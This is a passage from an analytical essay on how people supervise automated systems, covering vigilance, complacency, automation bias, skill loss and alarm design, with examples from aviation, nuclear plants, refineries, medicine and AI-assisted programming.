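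The autopilot changed mode when someone pushed on the column, as its designers intended, so no part had broken. For the crew, though, the effect was the same as that of a passive failure, because a correction they were counting on had stopped.

For most of those minutes nobody was watching the automation, so the accident doesn't prove that people should not be left to watch it. The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor their instruments and their preoccupation with the landing gear. A pilot flying by hand would have had to look at the altimeter to stay at 2,000 feet, but a crew investigating a fault while also flying by hand might have missed something else. Gawron cites the accident as an example of tunnel vision, which also appeared in an experiment with 39 maritime students who had to diagnose several disturbances. The students worked through the problems one at a time and took longer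 when some of the alarms were false.

### Two hours at the clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed the faint echoes of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a two-hour test in which observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This decline over time is called the *vigilance decrement*.

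Mackworth's result has several competing explanations. One is that monotony makes people less alert or lets their thoughts wander. This fits the evidence in Gawron's review that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock improve detection. Another is that the effort of watching closely drains attention faster than it recovers. People often rate vigilance tasks as demanding, and performance tends to fall faster when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a bored watcher may need more to do, while an exhausted one needs a rest or an easier task.

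A third explanation is that observers came to expect few signals. Only one step in 150 on Mackworth's clock was a signal, so they may have demanded stronger evidence before pressing the key. Signal detection theory can help distinguish this caution from a loss of ability. Suppose a watcher detects 84% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 16%, as the room's alarm does with a threshold of 19 °C. If the watcher becomes more cautious, as if the threshold were lowered to 18.5 °C, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. If the watcher instead becomes worse at telling faulty readings from healthy ones, hits may fall to 69% while false alarms stay at 16%. Experiments have found both patterns, so a drop in hits alone does not show that attention has failed.

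The experiments comparing watching with controlling gave this decline, the vigilance decrement, little chance to appear. Wickens and Kessel's trials lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures, so their watchers expected a failure about every half-minute. Real supervisors may wait months for one.

Work in most control rooms is also less monotonous than watching Mackworth's clock, because operators talk, write logs, adjust equipment and respond to alarms. The signals they watch for also tend to last longer. A double jump is over in a second, while a room with a failed heater will still be cold when someone next checks the thermometer. If a watcher misses a quarter of faults on any one look, three independent looks would miss only about 1.6%, but looks are seldom independent. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked their position every hour for more than a day and made the same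 mistake each time.

The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to jobs that resemble Mackworth's test, such as watching a sonar screen for faint, brief echoes. In a control room, the rarity of failures may matter more than the length of the watch. Mackworth's observers saw 24 signals an hour, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often an operator would miss a failure that occurs once in several years.

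## How reliance and disuse weaken the operator

The people in most of these experiments had practised their task recently and expected a failure within minutes. An operator who supervises the same machine for years may check it less often and accept its advice more readily. They may also lose the skills needed to take over when the machine fails. Researchers have found signs of both changes but disagree about how serious the changes are and when they count as a mistake.

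### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* argues that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who considers operators unreliable tries to eliminate them by automating every task that can be specified. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, often with little support. The operator also has to cope with the designer's own errors, which Bainbridge considers a major source of trouble. She notes that people with data on these errors were reluctant to publish.

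An operator who only monitors a process loses practice at controlling it. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that without use people lose their feel for when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when taking over. A practised operator can act open-loop because he or she knows what a command will do, but one who is out of practice has to wait for the result and may be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or a badly judged command.

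Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge says this knowledge develops only when people apply it and see whether it works, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Former manual operators supervised many of the automated plants of her time, and she reports a concern that these plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire.

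Even an expert needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. The work may also be harder than usual because something has already gone wrong.

Finally, the operator has to judge a machine that was installed because it does the job better than people do. A computer can weigh more factors in less time, so a person cannot check every decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks how the operator is to know which decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

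Alarms only partly solve the problem, since somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge also doubts the old remedy of having operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* similarly copied down the ship's coordinates every hour and missed the letters "DR" beside them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

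Bainbridge's paper offers few measurements, and some steps of its argument are stronger than others. The last step holds best where a decision's results are hard to see or arrive too late. Where the results are visible, a person can reject a bad outcome without being able to make better decisions than the computer. The occupant of the heated room can notice that it is cold without knowing how to calculate a command. Automation can also leave an operator better prepared. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots reported planning further ahead under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to steer. In abnormal weather they planned less, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it.

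### A steady record and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how an automated system's track record affects the people who supervise it. In two experiments with 40 people in all, an automatic routine monitored a simulated aircraft for malfunctions, and participants had to catch those it missed. In the main comparison, they also did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, in four 30-minute sessions. For some participants the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

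After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They were therefore able to see the failures, but were less attentive to them when they had other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once.

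The constant condition included automation that was consistently poor, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a steady record, good or bad, gives people little reason to reconsider how they divide their attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses a computer simulation of the operator to reproduce both the effect of variable reliability and the finding that periodically returning control to the person prevents complacency.

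Parasuraman and colleagues summarized a study in 1996 in which detection fell from 70% to under 40% once automation checked the engines. Pilots in that study detected under 60%. Gawron also reports that in another experiment, people caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable.

These figures describe the person, and the person and machine together may still do much better than the person alone. Suppose automation catches a share R of all malfunctions and the person catches a share d of the rest. The share that both miss is

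(1 − R) × (1 − d)

A person working alone who detects 70% of malfunctions misses 30 out of 100. If automation catches 90 and the person catches 40% of the remaining ten, six go unnoticed. If the person's detection rate stays at 40%, the combination misses fewer malfunctions than the person alone whenever the automation catches more than half. This comparison treats all malfunctions as equally serious, but the six that remain could be the worst, and they are likely to include kinds that the automation's designers never listed.

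### When it pays not to check

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that missed failures alone do not show complacency. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention between them, and will miss some failures even when dividing it as well as possible. When automation is very reliable, the best strategy may be to check it only rarely.

Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance of a failure in any interval and B the amount saved by catching one. Checking in every interval pays only if

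p × B > c, or B > c / p

If a check takes one minute and a failure occurs once in 10,000 intervals, the check is worthwhile only if catching the failure saves more than 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days. Catching a failed room heater would rarely save that much. Catching an aircraft's failure to hold its altitude near the ground could save far more, so even a tiny chance of failure justifies frequent looks at the altimeter. If a glance takes only six seconds, the saving needs to exceed only 1,000 minutes. The same calculation applies to a person who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time.

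Many failures last until someone notices them, so the operator can also check at longer gaps. Suppose an unnoticed failure costs h minutes per interval and the operator checks once every n intervals. A failure then goes unnoticed for about n/2 intervals on average, and the total cost per interval is roughly

c/n + p × h × n/2

This is smallest when n = √(2c / (p × h)). The table takes c as one minute.

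| Chance of failure per interval | Cost per interval until noticed | Best gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 minutes | 100 intervals |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 minutes | 10 intervals |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 minutes | 1,000 intervals |

An operator who follows the first row notices a failure about 50 intervals late on average. Checking more often would have done more harm than good, so this delay isn't complacency, though it might look that way to someone who knows only about the delay. The same checking schedule would be complacent in the second row, where the best gap between checks is only ten intervals.

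To show complacency, researchers need to record how often people checked, using their eye movements or the readings they called up, and calculate how often they should have checked given what they knew. People were complacent if they checked less often than they should have. The evidence would be stronger if their checking didn't increase after they learned that a failure had become more likely or more serious.

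In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the readings that engineering students looked up with those needed to confirm an automatic aid's fault diagnosis. Students often checked too few readings, though those who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more. Insufficient checking is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, because the researchers had defined sufficient checking independently of whether students caught the failures.

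*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a calculation of this kind to earlier data from a flight simulation. In its model, unlike the simple formula above, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than other participants, which seems to suggest complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. They may instead have performed poorly at the start because they were still learning how to divide their attention.

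Real operators rarely know p. If automation has run for 3,000 intervals without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, since a run that long would occur about 5% of the time at that rate. The record therefore doesn't justify inferring a rate of one in 10,000. Operators also have no good estimate of B for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Moray and Inagaki's objection is thus a sound warning against blaming operators after the fact, but operators cannot use it to decide how seldom they can safely check a new system.

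### Targets that hardly ever appear

People also miss rare things while they are looking for them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasizes that the signal in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, whereas airport screeners and radiologists can study an image for as long as they choose. They still miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%.

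Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed it, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare. In North American breast screening, three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of these misses, since some targets are hard to see or deliberately hidden.

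People miss things partly because they stop looking too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at. People may also get used to answering "nothing there" and press that key too quickly.

A change in the threshold for saying yes can have the same effect, and it may be sensible. As with the heater alarm, when faults are rare, the threshold that makes the fewest errors misses most of them. People who become more reluctant to say yes when targets are rare are therefore responding sensibly if misses and false alarms are equally bad. But in cancer screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second examination.

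Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who first studied this effect in visual search experiments, tried seven remedies. These included having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly and adding common targets to the rare ones. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people whether their answers were right. False alarms also increased, which suggests that people lowered their threshold for reporting a target rather than becoming better at telling targets from harmless objects.

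Later attempts to improve people's searches also had mixed results. Showing people where they had looked did not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known targets gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward.

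Noticing an unanticipated failure of automation is harder than the task in the search experiments. Screeners know in advance what a knife or a tumour looks like. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1%. An operator may meet a given failure once in a career, or may never have heard of it.

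### Following the machine's cue

An automated aid can mislead an operator even when better evidence is available. *Automation bias* includes both failing to act because the aid gives no warning and acting on a wrong warning or recommendation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students do a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

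Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker here than against a simple count of missed failures, because the group without the aid shows that people could watch the gauges and still do their other tasks. The students had little at stake, though, and a pilot or plant operator may look more carefully before acting on bad advice. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

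How people receive advice may matter as well as what it recommends. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a ship. One system worked out the diagnosis by itself, and another required the student to enter values from the affected parts of the ship. Both systems gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. After the researchers removed both systems, students who had used the interactive one solved problems in a more structured way, so they seem to have learned more.

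### What airline pilots keep and lose

Operators who don't catch a problem early may still be able to take over if they remember how. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They recorded how often the pilots made significant errors in speed, altitude or course, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

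According to Inside Science, pilots without the autopilot could still follow steering instructions from the computer. When the researchers also turned off the *flight director*, the display that gives these instructions, pilots had to work out what to do from their instruments. With everything off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning. Many struggled to follow the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next or recognize that an instrument had failed. Recognizing a failed instrument is especially important here because a pilot who takes over from failed automation may also have to work out which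 readings are false.

This evidence partly contradicts and partly supports Bainbridge's argument. She expected physical skill to deteriorate, especially the judgement of how strongly and when to act, but these pilots had largely kept it. They had more difficulty with the kind of thinking that she says people retain only through use. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who more often thought about unrelated things while automation flew the aircraft did worse on the reasoning tasks. They suggest that pilots may keep these skills by actively following the flight, even when not flying by hand.

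The experiment measured pilots' performance at one point in time, so it did not measure how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map, and pilots whose thoughts wander may differ from others in many ways. These pilots had learned to fly by hand before spending years with automation, so the result may not apply to people who learn with automation from the start.

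### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. Some hospitals use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues asked whether Polish doctors who had begun using such software found fewer adenomas without it than they had before.

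Researchers examined colonoscopy records from four centres that introduced adenoma-detection software at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software, a decline of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise comparable, the doctors missed, or at least did not report, adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

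The software is only one possible explanation. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to gain or lose access, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who were busier or more tired might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture.

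With the software on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. If they had only fallen out of practice at working unaided, they should have done at least as well as before with the software's help. Either the patients or working conditions had changed, or doctors had also become less careful when the software was on. The study cannot separate these possibilities.

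Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit, such as waiting for the software to mark a spot even when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not for several months, then have all of them work without it.

### Learning to program with AI help

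Automation may keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn a new software library with or without an AI assistant. All could use written instructions and search the web. After completing two programming tasks, they took a quiz without AI help.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The largest gap was in questions about *debugging*, finding and correcting errors in a program. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could have been due to chance. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves. This may have taught them what the quiz tested, which would fit Bainbridge's claim that people learn by using knowledge and seeing the results.

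Random assignment makes this trial stronger than the colonoscopy study as evidence about cause. Its result is narrower, though, because the programmers took the quiz right after a short task and nobody tested them months later. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations or questioned the assistant about concepts tended to score well, while those who let it write everything tended to score badly. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored well because they were keener to learn.

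The trial concerns beginners, so it is most relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the generation that follows the manual operators. A programmer who can write working code but can't debug it is poorly prepared to notice an assistant's mistakes.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If reliance and disuse both weaken operators, people should perform worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of a task and leaves the person less to decide. In the heated room, the system with the lowest degree might only display temperatures. The next would infer that the heater is weak, the next would recommend a repair, and the highest would switch to a spare heater by itself.

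More automation improved performance and tended to reduce workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

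Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. Much of the evidence for it comes from simplified tasks and briefly trained people, whereas control-room crews have years of experience, have written procedures and check each other's work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off.

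Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Such a test needs automation that helps while it works and then fails unexpectedly, and enough crews to detect a moderate difference. Licensed crews are scarce, so experiments with them are usually small and can miss a real effect. But supporters of the lumberjack effect still need to demonstrate it in the workplaces where they want designers to rely on it. So far, the effect is reasonably well supported for briefly trained people in simplified simulations, but uncertain for experienced crews.

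A single scale for the degree of automation also leaves out what the operator can see and feel. Van den Eijkel and colleagues tested pilots who supervised the same autopilot during an engine failure and during icing. The pilots noticed the engine failure, which a gauge showed clearly, much sooner than the ice. The degree of automation was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

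## Designing automation whose failures are noticed

Designers can do little about the limits of human attention, but they can change what an automated system shows the people who supervise it. In an argument presented in 1989 and published in 1990, Norman blames many accidents on missing feedback to the operator rather than on automation itself. He thinks designers understandably leave this feedback out because the equipment works without it, so the job seems finished.

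### A silent autopilot and a talkative first officer

Norman compares two imagined flights in which the captain hands over control, first to the autopilot and then to the first officer, who flies by hand. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates silently and the crew find out only by chance. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. Norman expects the crew would then almost certainly find the problem much earlier.

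He also describes an accident without automation. In 1979 a captain was landing a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, when the first officer told him that the approach was too low and got no answer. The first officer did not find this odd, because the captain rarely answered and often flew low. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. He was incapacitated, and possibly already dead from a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, leaving the captain dead and the first officer and six passengers seriously injured. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and 25% of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

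The Cape Cod case supports Norman's claim that a silent person can be as hard to supervise as a silent machine. But it also shows how much his comparison depends on the first officer speaking up. People can correct for a fault without noticing, as two of the pilots who flew by hand in the icing experiment may have done. Norman planned an experiment on his two imagined flights, but his paper includes no results from it.

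### Less intelligent or more intelligent?

Norman concludes that automation should become either less or more intelligent. At its intermediate level, it can take over routine work but cannot handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would.

Less capable automation hides failures less. A weakened heater is easier to notice under proportional control or a fixed command than under integral action, but these simpler controllers also hold the temperature less well when the heater works properly. Bainbridge instead recommends that if operators have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

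Better feedback does not always require more capable automation. A short program could compare the heater's command with the outdoor temperature and report when the command is unusually high. Norman agrees that any competent programmer could write such a monitor for one known problem. He considered the general case unsolved, because the next anomaly will involve a different system and the machine has to report it without becoming a nuisance. Greater intelligence would help with that, but the machine would still need sensors that collect the relevant evidence.

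Norman's *The Human Side of Automation* (2014) applies the argument to cars. He favours full automation and considers partial automation the dangerous stage, because drivers stop paying attention and may then have only one or two seconds to react. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is consistent with part of this claim, since it found that people coped worse with failures when more of the work had been automated. It does not test whether the danger falls when the car needs no human supervision. Owners and engineers still need to learn about faults in a fully automated car.

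Norman's demand for feedback therefore has better support than his advice about intelligence. Seven design principles follow from the demand for feedback and from the accidents. Researchers have tested only a few of these principles in controlled trials, so much of the evidence comes from investigators' judgements after something went wrong.

### 1. Show control effort and remaining margin

A heater at 62.5% seems to have plenty of power left, but the occupant may not know how much cold weather that covers. A more useful display would show the lowest outdoor temperature at which the heater can still hold 20 °C. The controller can estimate the effect of each point of command, g, from its current readings:

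g = (T − T_out) / u

The limit is then 20 − 100 × g. When it is 0 °C outdoors and the command is 62.5%, g is 0.32 and the limit is −12 °C, compared with −20 °C for a healthy heater. An owner who expects nights of −15 °C knows the system needs attention before those nights arrive.

The estimate does not require a diagnosis, so it is useful for failures that nobody listed. If an open window has raised the heat loss by a quarter, the display also shows −12 °C, which is correct. The estimate is less reliable in mild weather. At 18 °C outdoors a healthy heater needs a command of only 5%, so an error of 1 °C in either thermometer changes g by half. An indoor thermometer that reads high is worse, because it makes the display falsely reassuring. If it reads 3 °C high when it is 0 °C outdoors, the command falls to 42.5% and the display shows a limit of about −27 °C.

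Bainbridge similarly recommends that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. The icing experiment, in which pilots who held the control column noticed the problem sooner, provides limited support. The crews who overlooked a turned control wheel show that the information also has to be conspicuous. In his 2014 talk, Norman suggests signals like a parking sensor's beeps, which speed up as the car nears an obstacle. A driver can interpret them without looking at a screen, but too many such signals would be confusing.

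Operators may also see that a controller has no margin left and still not solve the problem. On 20 September 2022, a fire at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. Earlier that day, a leak had forced staff to shut down one unit, which left only one outlet for naphtha, a flammable liquid, from a drum upstream. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found in its 2024 report that the valve on this outlet was fully or almost fully open for most of the time between 13:30 and 15:30. The level in the drum was above its highest alarm point at those times. The control system was saturated, and the flow exceeded its meter's range, so the meter could not show by how much. The refinery kept feeding oil to the tower that filled the drum.

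### 2. Show the measured state and not the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed.

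Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the pumps were overfilling the system and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core then went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

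A light connected to a valve's command can show that the valve is open when it is shut, just as a panel can show 50% after a heater has burnt out. A switch on the valve itself would measure its position, but it adds another part that can fail. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. A display should therefore show the command and the measured position separately, with an alarm if they disagree. A downstream flow meter can provide a further check because it does not depend on the switch.

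A real measurement can also mislead if people treat it as a measurement of something else. The operators at Three Mile Island watched the water level in the *pressurizer*, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, and inferred that the whole system was nearly full. A better valve light would have removed another false cue, but not this one. The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers analysed the incident and warned about its implications, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

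### 3. Fail obviously

Bainbridge writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She opposes designing machines for *graceful degradation*, a gradual loss of performance as parts fail. In a machine, this makes failures harder to notice, although it appears as a human strength in lists that compare people with machines.

Graceful degradation is useful because partial service is often much better than none. A heater with one of its four elements burnt out can still keep a house warm on most winter days. If the controller switched the heater off at the first fault, the owner would soon notice, but the pipes might freeze. Ariane 5's inertial units stopped as soon as they detected an error, and the rocket was lost.

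These aims conflict only if the loss of service is the only sign of the fault. The controller can keep heating with three elements and display a message until somebody repairs the fourth. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver kept supplying the autopilot with positions by switching to dead reckoning, but its audible warning lasted only one second.

The message also needs to identify what has failed. In the experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, a general caution light did little to help pilots notice that an autopilot had stopped responding, while a panel that identified the failure helped a great deal. This evidence is unusually direct, although it comes from a simulator.

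Designers can sometimes choose parts whose failures are easy to recognize. Many industrial sensors send their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A broken wire gives zero current, which is outside the valid range. If the scale began at zero, a heating controller could read a broken wire as extreme cold and turn the heater to full power. This method does not detect a sensor that sticks at a plausible value.

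If the owner never looks at the panel, the controller could lower the set point to 18 °C whenever it detects a heater fault. The room would be cool enough to prompt someone to investigate but warm enough to protect the pipes. Deliberately letting the room get colder would be unacceptable in a hospital ward. The method also works only for faults the controller can detect, so it would not reveal a slowly drifting thermometer unless there were a second one to compare it with.

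### 4. Limit alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it checks a machine every hour and that one check in 10,000 coincides with a failure. The monitor detects 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the expected numbers are

real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The share of alarms that are real is

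0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99 times in 100. The alarm is still informative, because the chance of a failure is about one in 100 when it sounds, up from one in 10,000 beforehand. That may justify a quick second check, but it seldom justifies an expensive shutdown.

Even if the monitor detected every failure, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting its false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would raise that share to about half. Requiring two independent monitors to agree before raising an alarm would have nearly the same effect, detecting 98% of failures and giving false alarms in 0.01% of healthy checks. However, the second monitor costs money, the pair misses one more failure in 100 than a single monitor does, and any shared cause of false alarms reduces the benefit.

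Even correct alarms can also overwhelm an operator, because a single fault can disturb many measurements and so set off many alarms. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of disturbances that began with a lightning storm. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective and that the control panel's graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed.

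Alarm floods still occurred long after Milford Haven. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, operators at the Toledo refinery received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, an average of about five a minute. AIHA (2024), a professional association for workplace health and safety, cites the report's guideline that people can respond to at most ten alarms in ten minutes. In the worst ten minutes at Toledo, operators received 281. One alarm, for high pressure in the tower, sounded continuously for about eight hours, so it could no longer alert operators to anything new.

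At Three Mile Island, over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The company that designed the control room had recognized this danger but never resolved it. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind events. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that even in normal operation, at least 52 alarms were always lit.

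One remedy is to group alarms that have a common cause. If a pump stops, the display can show the pump alarm first and put the resulting low-flow and high-temperature alarms behind it. But designers must predict which alarms belong together. If a pipe bursts just after the pump stops, the rule may group the low-flow alarm with the pump alarm and so hide the burst. Operators should therefore be able to see the grouped alarms, and an alarm that does not fit the expected pattern should stay separate.

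After the Toledo refinery accident, CSB recommended targets for the number and duration of alarm floods, the number of alarms in each flood, and the peak alarm rate. The refinery's present operator now tracks such measures daily and monthly, as CSB confirmed when it closed one of its recommendations. These figures measure whether floods become rarer, but not whether operators notice more of the alarms that matter. A company could also improve its figures by deleting alarms that it needs.

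### 5. Keep the monitor independent and make silence an alarm

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without warning. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and switched off. The Register (2004) reported that the operators did not know their information was out of date and discounted telephone calls about worsening conditions on their grid. The failures led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

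The absence of alarms was itself evidence that the alarm system had failed. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the operators received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system.

How much a silence reveals depends on how often alarms normally occur. If they arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the probability of none in t hours is

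P = e^(−λt)

At six alarms an hour, a healthy system would be silent for only about one in 8,100 periods of 90 minutes. At one alarm a day, it would be silent for 94% of such periods, so the operator would learn almost nothing from the silence. Real alarms come in bursts, which makes long silences more common than the formula predicts.

A system that normally has few alarms therefore needs a regular signal to show that it is working. A *watchdog timer* counts down and sounds an alarm if it reaches zero. The program it monitors has to keep resetting it, so the alarm sounds if the program stops. This is one form of what Bainbridge calls "alarms on alarms".

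The designer has to decide how many missed signals to tolerate. Suppose the program sends one every minute and the connection loses 1% of them at random. An alarm set to sound at the first missing signal would go off falsely about once every 100 minutes. Waiting for three missing signals in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but would delay the report of a real failure by two minutes.

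A watchdog can miss a failure if the part that sends the signal keeps running after the useful part has stopped. A stronger test puts an artificial fault into the sensor's input and checks that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. This tests the whole path, but it briefly interrupts normal monitoring and adds an alarm that the operator must recognize as a test.

The watchdog also needs its own timer and a separate way to alert someone. If it shares a power supply with the alarm system, one power failure can disable both. Bainbridge cites a suggestion for displays that follows the same reasoning. Direct wiring would carry the main process information, and the computer would supply the numerical detail, so a computer failure would not leave the operator without any instruments. These designs require duplicate equipment, which somebody has to maintain even though it is rarely needed.

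### 6. Return control to the operator and insert test failures

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Where that idea is laughable, she says, they must practise on a simulator. Manual control maintains skill and can reveal a fault that feedback has been hiding, as it did for the crew with the leaking fuel tank.

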